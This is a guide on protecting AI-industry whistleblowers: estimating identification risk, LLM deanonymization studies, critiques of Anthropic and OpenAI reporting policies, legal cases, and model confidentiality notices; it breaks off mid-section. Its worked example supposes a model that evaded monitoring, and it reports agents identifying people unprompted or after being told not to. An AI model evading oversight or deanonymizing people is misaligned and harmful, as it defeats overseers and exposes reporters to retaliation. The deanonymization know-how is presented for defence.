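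AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains how a user can put a question to experts. She writes a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify her or her company, submits it over Tor to a GlobaLeaks server in Germany, and uses a case code to return to the conversation. AIWI's staff help her refine the question and choose experts, then pass the answers back. They say they never act on a question without her consent, and they delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

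AIWI suggests checking whether a knowledgeable member of the user's team could tell who had asked a draft question. Such a teammate could identify the evaluator if she asked whether a company may copy the previous model's figures into a results page. She could instead ask when it is acceptable to rely on an earlier model's safety tests. After reading the answer, she might conclude that there is an innocent explanation, or learn which records would settle the matter.

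AIWI admits that complete security is never possible and that many of the risks are on the user's side. It advises her to use a private device and a public network she doesn't regularly use, and to remove her writing style with a language model that runs on her own machine. It also proposes a call through anonymous calling software, with the camera off and no real name. Someone with a recognisable voice may prefer text. The experts promise not to disclose the question, but they may use it to inform their research. If she later makes a report, she should word it differently from the question, so that nobody who has seen both can connect them.

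The answers can take several weeks, which is too slow for a model due out in ten days. A general question to Third Opinion probably doesn't legally count as a report, so it may not protect her from retaliation or prove that she raised the alarm. If she already knows the conduct is wrong and only wants to know what will happen to her if she reports it, she needs a lawyer. AIWI can put her in touch with organisations where legal privilege covers what she tells them.

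## Estimating the chance that a reporter is identified anyway

Even when a channel works as promised, an observer may be able to identify the reporter from the report itself. Before the report goes further, the reporter and the case handler can roughly estimate that risk with a list of names, some judgement and a little arithmetic. Working it out also shows them which details expose her most.

### Who could have written it

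The estimate is always for one particular observer. The best choice is usually the person who could do the reporter most harm, such as her head of department. The steps are:

1. List everyone who, as far as this observer can tell, knew the fact when the report went in. Include people who heard it second-hand, such as whoever typed up the minutes.
2. Go through the draft sentence by sentence and cross off anyone whom a detail rules out. Berendt and Schiffner give small meetings and restricted or logged files as typical reasons why a set shrinks, sometimes to one person. The time of submission can also rule people out if the observer knows who was at work.
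3. Weight the people who are left. Give the least likely person a 1 and everyone else a multiple of that, based on what the observer already knows: who objected before, who opened the file recently, whose phrases the report echoes, who was away that week.
4. Add up the weights and divide each one by the total. The result is each person's share of the observer's suspicion.
5. Note the reporter's own share and the largest share on the list.
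6. Change the draft and repeat. Then repeat once more with whatever the observer will learn from the investigation.

If she has sent earlier reports under the same case code, only people who fit all of them belong on the list.

Multiplying how much each clue narrows the list of possible reporters works only if the clues are independent. If a reporter objected in February and the report repeats phrases they used then, the observer has something closer to one clue than two.

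The reporter usually knows more about who objected and who was in the room, while the case handler knows what information the investigation will require. In a confidential channel, they can go through the steps together by telephone. In a pseudonymous channel, the handler should send her the steps and let her make the estimate herself, because her answers would also help him work out who she is. He shouldn't request an access log to make the list, since that would alert whoever keeps the log. The completed worksheet ranks the people who might be the reporter, so neither of them should keep it.

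### A worked example

Suppose twelve people at an AI developer know that a model evaded its monitoring during internal use, and that the company left the incident out of its published risk report. One of them drafts a report saying that managers decided to leave it out "at the meeting on 3 March". Four of the twelve attended that meeting, not counting the director who chaired it. One of the four had argued in February that the incident should be included.

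| What the director has to go on | People who fit | The objector's share | Each other person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| The fact and the meeting date | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| The fact, the date and the February objection | 4 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| The fact and the objection, without the date | 12 | 31.3% | 6.3% |

In the third row, the director thinks the objector is five times as likely to have reported as any of the other three. The weights 5, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 8, so the director gives the objector a 5/8 chance of being the reporter and each of the others a 1/8 chance.

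Leaving out the date, as in the last row, puts all twelve people back on the list, raises the total weight to 16, and halves the objector's share. Whether to leave it out depends on whether the case handler can find the decision without it. Leaving it out also helps only as long as the director doesn't learn the date another way, such as from a request for the minutes of 3 March.

The multiple of five is a guess about how strongly the director suspects the objector. If the director thinks the objector is only twice as likely as each of the others to be the reporter, the share is 40%; if ten times as likely, it is 77%. A low and a high multiple are both worth trying, to see whether the decision would change.

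These shares describe the director's suspicions, but the reporter, unlike him, knows whether she is the objector. If he acts on his best guess, he will always pick the objector, and he will be wrong if the reporter is one of the other three. Even if his weights are sound, the objector had nothing to do with the report in three cases out of eight. A reporter who isn't the objector should consider, before she sends anything, that a colleague may suffer for it.

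### Why one figure for the whole group misleads

Privacy engineers often sum up a list like this as an effective size, meaning the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer just as uncertain. They calculate it from the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For the four people at the meeting:

entropy = −(0.625 × log₂ 0.625 + 3 × 0.125 × log₂ 0.125) ≈ 1.55 bits

effective size = 2^1.55 ≈ 2.9 people

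The objector's share is nearly two in three and everyone else's is one in eight, so nobody on the list faces the risk of about one in three that an effective size of 2.9 suggests.

The gap can be much wider in a large group. Suppose 400 people receive a message and one of them objects to it straight away, so an observer thinks she is 100 times as likely as each of the others to have reported it. The effective size is about 198 people, which suggests a risk of 0.5%, but her own share is 100/499, or 20%. The effective size is useful for comparing two designs of a channel, but a particular reporter learns very little from it and should look at her own share and the largest one instead.

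### How much of the risk comes from the channel

An observer can also learn the name through the channel, for instance from a careless case handler or a log. To compare the two risks, assume a 2% chance that the channel leaks the name, independent of what the report says. Assume too that everyone in the set is equally likely and that the observer makes one guess. The reporter stays hidden only if the channel holds and the guess misses:

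total risk = 1 − (1 − 1/number of people) × (1 − chance of a leak)

| | Four people know | 400 people know |
|---|---|---|
| No leak possible | 25% | 0.25% |
| 2% chance of a leak | 26.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% chance of a leak | 40% | 20.2% |

All these figures are illustrative. The closest thing to a measured leak rate is probably the statement that NASA's aviation scheme has had no breaches in fifty years, and that is only one programme.

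When four people know, a perfect channel would lower the risk only from 26.5% to 25%. The reporter gains more from changing the text, or from choosing a recipient who can investigate without drawing attention to the four. She can then choose the channel mainly for its other benefits, such as proof that she reported. When 400 people know, about nine-tenths of the risk comes from the channel, so using a private device and a system that keeps no logs is well worth the effort. The last row roughly represents writing on a work laptop. Carelessness of that kind adds substantial risk in both cases, even though the reporter in the group of four was already exposed.

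The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A small set of suspects makes it easier to find a trace that the channel left, because a security team with four suspects has to check only four laptops. Many leaks are also partial. An arrival time of 22:05 on a Tuesday doesn't reveal the reporter's name, but it may rule people out. Partial leaks like this belong in step 2, and the separate leak figure should cover only leaks of the name itself.

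The formula also assumes that the observer guesses only once, but a real observer can question all four people or look for a pretext to move them all off the project.

### Language models have made the search cheaper

Until recently, many reporters could count on observers not bothering to identify them. Several 2026 studies suggest that this protection is disappearing. They report precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets whom the attacker correctly identifies.

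*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, and link to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. The researchers removed names, links and handles, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

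In a second experiment, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts without searching the web. With the threshold set so that 99% of guesses were right, they found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older statistical method found it for 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues also found that a larger pool of candidates protected people less than simple division would suggest. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Extra people protect someone only if they resemble her, and people who revealed more detail were much easier to identify. When the researchers matched people across film forums on Reddit, again at 90% precision, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

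A few weak clues can be enough to identify someone when the list of candidates is fixed. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Agents received 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings by one target, with the stars and dates of those few slightly altered. From two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a method designed for the task in 2008. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, so language models don't always do better than the older method.

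The same researchers found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. Given an ordinary analysis task, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to a named person in 16 of 20 cases. If a case handler pastes a report into the company's AI assistant for a summary, the response could include a guess at who wrote the report, and that guess could remain in the assistant's records.

The most recent of these studies, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), generated 822 interviews about work from public information about real people. It tested fifteen set-ups of various models, and the best five each named 47% to 48% of the interviewees. For the six strongest set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the answers marked as highly confident were correct. An attacker can therefore use the model's confidence ratings to choose which guesses to act on.

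The models also named the wrong people. Sometimes the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, and about 82% of those answers named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

Wen and Li then tested several ways of protecting 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already de-anonymized. The models' average accuracy was 75% on the original text, 62% after software had masked names and other obvious identifiers, and 46% when a paraphrase followed the masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but doing that would ruin a report. Masking alone did so little because much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a length of time. A handler who removes only the names from a report will have the same problem.

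### Searches inside the company

An employer has better material for identifying a reporter than the public web provides. OpenAI's security staff reportedly use the leak-tracing version of ChatGPT, which in effect automates the first step of the procedure above.

The Decoder's February 2026 account relies on one unnamed person whom The Information described as familiar with the matter. Nobody outside the company knows what makes this version special, although OpenAI engineers have described an internal data-analysis agent that could do this work. This version reportedly produces a list of possible sources, but a person who had access to a file didn't necessarily leak it.

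There is now firmer evidence that OpenAI uses its models to look for individuals. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had helped it work out that a specific employee had planted a recording device. The authorities have charged an engineer, and the criminal complaint also cites camera footage and the engineer's queries to a productivity tool about meeting rooms. The alleged crime has nothing to do with reporting a safety concern, and the account of the models' role is OpenAI's own. But a company could combine the same kinds of records to look for a reporter.

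An employer can't reliably prevent such searches by telling its AI tools not to identify anyone. When Wen and Li gave the models such an instruction, average accuracy fell to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Keeping reports out of everything the company's AI tools can read is safer.

### Why the published figures may not apply to colleagues

These percentages cannot be applied directly to a workplace report, because the people in the studies had all put a good deal about themselves online and were unusually easy to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall figures, and Wen and Li warn against reading theirs as the risk to people in general. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%).

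In some ways, a reporter is harder to identify among her colleagues than a forum user is among strangers. Her report may be only a page long, while a forum user may leave hundreds of comments. Facts that distinguish one person among 89,000, such as a city, a degree and a profession, may be the same for everyone on her team. Colleagues also share jargon, which makes her writing style less revealing.

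The research on writing style supports some scepticism about short texts:

- Older methods needed several thousand words to pick the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023).
- *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which studied personal narratives averaging 244 words, set aside a traditional word-frequency measure because it suits short texts less well.
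- Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked a language-model agent whether news articles were by a particular journalist. Without a prepared database it scored about 0.62 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin would give about 0.5. With more than one possible journalist the score fell below 0.3.

Other differences favour the observer. On the open web, the hard part is finding the right person at all. In Wen and Li's tests, the models named the right person 91% of the time once that person appeared in the search results. A manager who starts from a staff list can skip much of that search. Employers also hold years of their staff's emails and memos, which could help a lot. When Zhang and Zhang gave their agent a database of earlier articles, the true author made its shortlist of 20 in 78% of cases, up from 1%. A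 manager also may not need close to 90% precision, since a suspicion may be enough when he is deciding whom to make redundant.

For a one-page report, style alone probably justifies a weight of no more than two, unless the text contains a phrase that people associate with her. She can reduce this weight by having a language model on her own machine rewrite the draft. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) found that moving students' posts closer to the average style of similar writers made the authors harder to identify. But rewriting doesn't change the facts in the report, and only four people were at the meeting.

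The studies are better evidence of how much effort it takes to identify a reporter than of how likely it is to happen. An observer who would never have taken a week to compare documents may well spend a few dollars, so the estimate should include people who are only curious. It should also allow for better tools later, since anyone who keeps a copy of the report can search again with a stronger model. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, a model from April 2025 using web search identified 42% of the subjects, and one from July 2026 identified 95%.

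### From a calculation to a band

Once the reporter and the case handler have done the sum, they should turn it into one of a few bands and forget the decimals. Four bands are enough:

| Band | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A hundred or more people fit, and nothing makes the reporter stand out | A message that went to 400 staff |
| Moderate | Roughly ten to a hundred people fit, and nothing makes her stand out | The twelve who know of the incident, if nobody has objected and the report gives no date |
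| High | Fewer than about ten people fit, or the observer has some reason to suspect her | The evaluator, one of six who can open the results page |
| Very high | She is the observer's first guess, or the only person who fits | The objector who was at the meeting on 3 March |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a case near one belongs in the higher band. The bands assume that the channel is sound. If the reporter wrote on a work laptop, or the case handler answers to the person she accuses, the report should move up at least one band. A reporter may also be in different bands for different observers, for example low for the press and very high for her director.

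The main reason to withhold the percentage from the reporter is that nobody can check it. A weather forecaster who says "30%" many times can find out whether it rained on about 30% of those days. A case handler sees few reports and often never learns whether anyone guessed who wrote them, so he can't find out whether his weights are wrong. The decimal point in the objector's 62.5% makes it look like a measurement, but the figure could just as well have been 40% or 77%.

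A reporter who hears "12.5%" may also misread it as the chance that something bad will happen to her. The figure measures only one observer's suspicion on one day, before any further details come out. It doesn't measure the chance that the observer will act on that suspicion, or the chance of retaliation, which depends on who the observer is and what the law allows.

The handler can give her the reasoning behind the band, such as how many people fit and which detail narrows the list (the next section covers how to phrase this). She can check those facts against what she knows and may be able to correct them. If he says that four people were at the meeting, she may remember that two more joined by video, or that the director had asked her about the incident the day before.

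## Writing a promise that is true

Most reporters decide whether to trust a channel after reading a few sentences above a form, without being able to inspect the hotline vendor's logs or question the case handler. Those sentences usually contain promises about how the channel's staff will behave, what the staff are able to find out, and what will happen to the reporter afterwards. Each promise needs different evidence, and the staff can rarely guarantee what will happen afterwards.

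### Will not, cannot, and won't happen to you

"We will not pass on your name" is a promise about conduct. It is true if the people who hold the name know the rule, have the authority to refuse requests for the name, and do refuse them. An access log and a penalty for leaking are good evidence that the promise is true. The promise always needs an exception, because a court can order disclosure.

Whether "We cannot see your network address" is true depends on how the system is designed, not on what the staff intend. The usual mistake is to claim too much, for instance by letting "we" include the vendor when only the case handler is unable to see the address.

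"You will not suffer for reporting" is a prediction about what other people will do, including managers who have never heard from the channel. A case handler can't stop them guessing who reported, doesn't set their budgets and may not hear about a bad pay review. An employer has more power over them, but even its promise is hard to check, because whether a dismissal was retaliation depends on the motive. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. According to the paper, almost nobody could prove retaliation. The three researchers' dismissals in autumn 2026 are just as hard to judge from outside. OpenAI denies dismissing them for speaking out, but according to Koch and his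 co-writers, Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

A channel can replace the prediction with a promise about something it controls, such as "If you tell us that you have been demoted, a board member will review the decision within ten days." It can also name a law that protects the reporter, if a lawyer has confirmed that it applies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they are little help to someone reporting a danger that isn't yet illegal.

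One way to test a draft promise is to ask whether it could become false even if the channel's staff did nothing wrong. "Nobody will learn who you are" fails, because the head of evaluations could identify the reporter by going through a list of six names. "We will not tell anyone who you are unless a court orders us to" passes, because only the channel's staff could break it.

### Anthropic's two versions

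Anthropic's December 2025 policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) told staff that the company "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter". Taken literally, "any reporter" includes someone who signs her report. "Unmask" is also too broad, because it covers every way of identifying a reporter, including guessing from what the report says. The same policy asks reporters for names, dates and places, which may be enough to identify them.

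Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to make the claim only for anonymous reports through the hotline, and added that it keeps reports "as confidential as possible". This is an improvement, since the claim is narrower and the company admits that confidentiality has limits. But a reporter can't tell from "as possible" whether the company would disclose a report only under a court order, or also when an investigation requires it or a manager is curious.

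The revised policy still asks for names, dates and places, which is reasonable because nobody can investigate a report that has none of them. The request needs a warning beside it, such as "These details help us investigate, but they can also help people guess who you are. Leave out anything we could find for ourselves."

Anthropic is more precise about who receives a report. According to AIWI, reports under the December policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. A reporter knows who will read her report first and can decide whether she trusts that person.

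Anthropic also states that the law protects employees from retaliation if they raise RSP breaches internally. AIWI notes that this statement could have various legal bases and wanted to clarify which one the company meant. A company's promise not to retaliate doesn't make a statute apply, and California's SB 53 may protect only some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic wrote the February text to match version 3.0 of the RSP, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. An employee should check her concern against the current RSP and look for a newer reporting policy too.

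### What OpenAI gained and lost in its revision

In its policy dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) tells anyone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This is more precise than Anthropic's wording because it names the information the company can't get. It does not cover what the vendor holds, what OpenAI's own network logs record or what the report itself could reveal about the reporter.

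An earlier version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the line. That ban covered every method, including searching Slack messages or listing who had opened a file. The 2026 policy doesn't repeat it. OpenAI does promise to "respect your request for anonymity" when someone raises a safety concern, which could be read as ruling out a search, but a security officer who wanted to run one would have more room to argue that it was allowed. The ban may survive in another internal policy, but an employee couldn't tell that from this one.

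The two sentences work best together because the one about metadata describes a technical barrier and the ban covers the methods that barrier doesn't stop. If OpenAI's security team has a tool that searches internal messages for the sources of leaks, as The Information reported, the ban was the more valuable sentence.

OpenAI also promises to share information only with "a limited number of people on a strict need-to-know basis". Other parts of the policy indicate who these people are likely to be. Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security usually leads a misconduct investigation, often with human resources, and the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager". For a safety concern, Compliance consults subject-matter experts and may go to senior leadership or a board committee.

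OpenAI deserves credit for listing these teams. But if the evaluator worked at OpenAI, the obvious experts on her results page would be the five other people who can open it. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and mentions no such check for safety concerns.

The most careful promise is in the appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. The company promises not to disclose a reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it "directly or indirectly", to anyone beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent. This includes details in the report that could identify her. The company makes an exception where the law requires disclosure, and says it will tell her beforehand if the law allows.

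The consent rule appears only in the EU appendix, so employees elsewhere can't tell whether they have similar protection, as AIWI points out. OpenAI also mentions compelled disclosure only in the appendices for the EU and the United Arab Emirates. American courts can order disclosure too, but an employee in San Francisco won't learn that from the part of the policy that applies to her. OpenAI could fix both problems by moving the EU paragraph into the main text.

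OpenAI forbids retaliation and threatens discipline for it, a rule the company can enforce. It also predicts that "OpenAI will protect you from Retaliation". But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who was retaliating would probably describe it that way. AIWI adds that nothing in the policy establishes that an employee could enforce the promise in court beyond what statutes already give her. OpenAI also makes a more modest commitment that it can keep, saying it may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case to ask about retaliation.

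In July 2026, the website of OpenAI (2026) still presented the January text as the current policy.

The table suggests narrower wording for the sentences discussed above. Each rewrite is usable only if the check in the last column succeeds.

| Published wording | A narrower version | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter" (Anthropic, December 2025) | "The vendor gives us no name, network address or device details with an anonymous report. We could still guess who you are from what you write." | The vendor contract, and a test report |
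| "as confidential as possible" (Anthropic, February 2026) | "Only the officer who receives your report will know your name, unless you agree or the law requires us to disclose it." | Who can open the case file and the officer's inbox |
| "no way to access the metadata" (OpenAI, January 2026) | "We cannot see the metadata. The vendor keeps the time of your report for 90 days. We forbid staff to try to find out who you are." | The vendor's logs, and whether the ban binds the security team |
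| "a limited number of people" (OpenAI, January 2026) | "Two people in Compliance will read your report. They will ask you before they show it to anyone on your team." | Whether Compliance can investigate on those terms |
| "will protect you from Retaliation" (OpenAI, January 2026) | "We forbid retaliation. If you tell us about a dismissal or pay cut, a board member will review it." | Whether the board has agreed, and has the power to reverse the decision |

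### The Boston College tapes

In 2001 Boston College began sponsoring interviews with people who had belonged to armed groups during the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland. Secrecy was very important to the interviewees because they risked prosecution and revenge. Chief Judge Lynch's opinion in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2012) describes what the college told the people involved.

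Before the project began, the college's librarian, who hadn't yet consulted a lawyer, warned the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, that he couldn't guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order. The contract between Moloney and the college then required each interviewee to receive a guarantee "to the extent American law allows". But the form that interviewees signed left those words out. It restricted access until after their death and included the words "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit's Belfast Project Decision* (2012), a lawyer's commentary on the case, points to the same omission.

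The contract required the college to use codes in place of names, and only the librarian and Moloney were to have the key. The college kept the tapes in a room that very few people could enter. These precautions didn't help once the authorities knew whom to ask about. In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died, and news reports revealed that academics had also interviewed Dolours Price, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA).

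In May 2011 the college received subpoenas for the interviews with Price and with Brendan Hughes, one of the two dead men. British police were investigating the abduction and killing of Jean McConville in 1972 and had asked the United States for help under a treaty. The college handed over the Hughes tapes because his death had ended the restriction. It fought the subpoena for Price's interviews, lost, and chose not to appeal.

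A second set of subpoenas sought anything about McConville in the project's other interviews with republicans. The district court ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews, but in 2013 the appeals court found that some of them had nothing to do with the subpoena (Justia, *United States v. Trs. of Boston College*, 2013), which cut the number to 11 (Inside Higher Ed, *Win for History Scholars*). This was a significant victory, as the college said, but 11 interviews were still at risk.

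Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, a researcher who had conducted 26 of the interview series, tried to join the case and then brought their own. The courts rejected both attempts, and the appeals court held that the treaty gave them no enforceable rights. The people closest to the interviewees therefore couldn't defend the promise in court, so the college decided how far to fight for it.

The same thing can happen in a company. An ombudsperson may make a promise in good faith, but the company's lawyers will answer any subpoena, so they should approve the wording first.

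A lawyer for Moloney and McIntyre told the appeals court that promises of confidentiality were "what made possible" the project, according to RCFP, an American press-freedom group. If so, the project might have got fewer interviews with a franker form (the next section covers how warnings affect people's willingness to report). Lynch notes that Columbia University's oral historians apparently do tell interviewees that a court can obtain whatever they say. An interviewee for the project who knew this could have left out a name or declined to take part.

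### When the editors overrule the promise

In *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, two newspapers had named a confidential source without a court ordering them to. Near the end of Minnesota's 1982 election campaign, Dan Cohen, who was working for the Republican side, offered journalists court records about an opposing candidate and asked them to keep his name secret. Journalists from both papers promised to do so, but their editors decided that his part in the story was news and printed his name. His employer fired him the same day.

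Cohen sued, and a jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages, and Minnesota's Supreme Court then struck out the rest, partly because it reasoned that enforcing the promise would violate the newspapers' freedom of the press.

The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the First Amendment didn't stop Cohen from suing under promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding when someone has relied on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. The state court restored the $200,000 in 1992, ten years after he lost his job.

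The ruling removed a constitutional defence but left state law to decide which promises of confidentiality are enforceable. An employee would also have to deal with her contract. AIWI notes that standard clauses in American technology companies let the employer end the job at will and typically preserve management's discretion. Still, a company that prints "we will never reveal your name" should assume that a court might enforce that promise.

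The journalists made a promise that their editors could overrule. A case handler is in the same position if the general counsel or chief executive can order him to open the file. The organization must either remove that power in the channel's rules or tell reporters in the notice who has it.

### A regulator that states its limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes safety concerns from people who work at nuclear plants. NRC (2017) promises in its brochure to protect their identity "to the greatest degree possible", which on its own is as vague as Anthropic's phrase. But it gives details elsewhere. In NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*, a worker can learn that:

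- she doesn't have to give her name, but many of the agency's telephones display the caller's number, and staff may record it;
- the agency will not normally disclose her identity if it can resolve the concern without doing so;
- if she tells the press that she reported, the agency may confirm it;
- if the agency or the Department of Labor investigates a complaint that her employer punished her, the employer will learn her name and that she complained;
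- the agency can't get her job or her back pay restored, so she has to apply to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

The last two points are unwelcome, but a reporter needs to know them before she chooses. She can keep her identity hidden or ask the government to investigate retaliation against her, but not both. An AI developer that promises anonymity and protection in the same paragraph should also explain this conflict.

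The NRC also often asks the employer to look into a technical concern. It leaves out names and other identifying details, tries to tell the reporter in advance, and lets her object. This gives her a chance to keep the inquiry from identifying her.

The agency also uses the word "confidential" carefully. *Commission Policy Statement on Protecting the Identity of Allegers and Confidential Sources* (Taylor, 1996) distinguishes ordinary reporters, whom the agency calls "allegers", from people to whom it has formally granted confidentiality. An older edition of the NRC brochure sets out the limits of each kind of protection under its own heading. A company could copy this by using "confidential" only for a written promise that lists its exceptions.

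However, NRC asks for as much specific information as possible and doesn't warn in these answers that the details may narrow the possible sources to a handful of workers. It also doesn't explain "not normally" there, so a worker has to look further or ask to learn what the exceptions are.

### What a notice must cover

A notice for reporters should answer six questions. The answers have to appear before the box where the reporter starts typing, as the warning does on NASA's aviation form, and each limit should appear next to the promise it limits.

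- Who will know? Give job titles and numbers, including anyone at the vendor. "Authorised staff" could mean two people or forty. If an outside expert may read the report, the notice should mention that too.
- What do we record, and for how long? Cover the name, the text, the time and the network address separately, because the answers often differ. State the deletion date, and say that a legal duty to keep evidence would suspend it.
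- When could someone force us to disclose it? Mention courts and regulators, say what they would get, and promise to tell the reporter first where the law allows. A one-way channel can't promise that.
- How could the report itself identify you? Name the details that usually do it: exact dates, quotations, attachments, and how the reporter came to know. Explain that an investigation can also point to her.
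- What can you change? She can choose the device, the wording, the timing and the recipient. If she can also approve the text or stop the inquiry, the notice should say until when.
- What happens if we break this promise? Say who will tell her, how soon, and who will investigate. OpenAI lists improper handling of personnel data as misconduct, but doesn't tell reporters what it would do for them if someone leaked their name.

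A general notice can't include how many people know a particular fact, so the case handler should add a sentence or two about this once he has read the report or heard an outline. He could write to the evaluator, "We think about six people could have known this, so the risk that someone guesses it was you is high. Have we missed anyone, and has anyone heard you mention it?" This gives her the risk band from the previous section and the reason for it.

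### Model notices

These notices are for someone reporting a fact that few people know. The job titles, periods and deadlines are examples. An operator should change any that don't match its own arrangements and delete any promise it can't keep.

For a confidential channel:

> **We will know your name.** The head of compliance and one deputy will see it, and they will not give it to anyone else unless you agree or the law requires it. We delete your name and contact details 30 days after we close the case, unless the law requires us to keep them. Until then, a court or regulator could order us to hand them over. We will tell you before we do, unless the law forbids it. We cannot stop people guessing who you are. If fewer than ten people know what you are reporting, someone may suspect you even if we keep every promise here. Before we contact anyone, we will show you the words we plan to use,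 and you can change them, ask us to wait or tell us to stop. If the law obliges us to go ahead, we will tell you first. We will give you a dated receipt, which is safest kept somewhere your employer cannot search. If we find that your name has leaked, we will tell you within two working days, and a board member will investigate. We cannot promise that nobody will treat you badly, but if someone does, you can tell us and the same board member will review it.

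For an anonymous channel with no way to reply:

> **We will not know your name unless you write it.** Two people in compliance will read your report. The company that hosts this form receives your network address while you are connected but does not store it. It stores your report and the date, and deletes them after one year unless the law requires it to keep them. Use your own device and network, because your employer may be able to see that you came here if you use a work one. What you write may also identify you. If fewer than ten people know something you report, assume that someone could guess it came from you. Leave out exact dates, quotations and how you found out, unless we need them to check the report. Tell us where to find a document instead of attaching it. We cannot contact you, so we cannot ask you before we request records, even if the request points to you. You cannot correct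 or withdraw the report, and you will have no proof that you sent it. If you need any of these things, use the form with a case code. A court could order us to hand over your report. If we discover a leak, we will announce it on our public website within two working days, because we have no other way to tell you.

For a pseudonymous channel:

> **We will not know your name, but we will know that all your messages come from the same person.** Two people in compliance will read them. The company that hosts this form stores the messages and their dates, but not your network address. It deletes them one year after we close the case, unless the law requires it to keep them. Your case code stops working on the same day. We recommend using your own device and network. Anyone who finds your code can read your messages and write to us as you, and we cannot replace a lost code. If fewer than ten people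 know what you are reporting, someone may guess that it was you, and each answer you give can make that easier. You can refuse any question. Before we ask anyone for records, we will describe the request here and wait five working days for your reply, though we may have to act sooner if there is an immediate danger. A court could order us to hand over everything stored under your code. We will post a message here first, unless the law forbids it. If we discover a leak, we will post a message here within two working days. While we do not know who you are, we cannot check whether anyone is punishing you. You can give us your name later, but you cannot take it back, so we recommend speaking to a lawyer first.

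The compliance office can't confirm every sentence in these notices by itself. Before publication, it should get written confirmation of the sentences about storage from the vendor, those about court orders from the company's lawyers, and the one about reviews from the board member. If any of them won't confirm a sentence, that sentence needs to change.

Each notice should also carry a date, and the channel should keep every old version. OpenAI's 2026 text omits the 2024 version's ban on seeking out anonymous reporters, so someone who reported in 2025 may reasonably wonder whether the ban still covers her. The notice can settle this by stating that later changes will not weaken the channel's promises about reports it has already received.

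## Telling reporters about the risk without silencing them

An accurate notice can still do harm if it discourages someone from reporting. If the case handler tells the evaluator that only six people could have written her report, she may not send it, and the company may release an untested model. If he doesn't tell her, she takes a risk with her career that she never agreed to.

Roberts, Brown and Olsen (2011) describe the same dilemma in *Whistling While They Work*, a guide for Australian public agencies based on surveys of more than 10,000 staff and 92 interviews. Assurances of confidentiality maintain a reporter's trust in the process. But the person receiving the report also has to admit that confidentiality may fail, which may deter the reporter and keep the organisation from hearing about a serious problem.

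### Who should decide

A case handler isn't entitled to hide the risk from the reporter, because she is the one who will bear it. The best argument for playing it down is that other people have more to lose than she does. If a skipped test leaves a dangerous capability undetected, the possible victims far outnumber the one employee who might lose her job, and they have no say in the conversation. That is a good reason for the handler to explain why her report matters, and even to urge her to make it.

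The reporter is the person best able to reduce the risk of being identified. If she knows before reporting that the details in her report fit only six people, she can change the wording, see a lawyer or go to a recipient outside the company. Hiding the risk to encourage reports also stops working once a reporter is unexpectedly identified. In a company of a few hundred people, colleagues will hear about it, and the next person with something to report will have good reason to keep quiet.

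An employer could also use warnings to discourage reports, simply by giving a long list of real dangers. A notice should therefore be as exact about what the channel can do for a reporter as about what it can't.

### Can a warning be realistic without deterring anyone?

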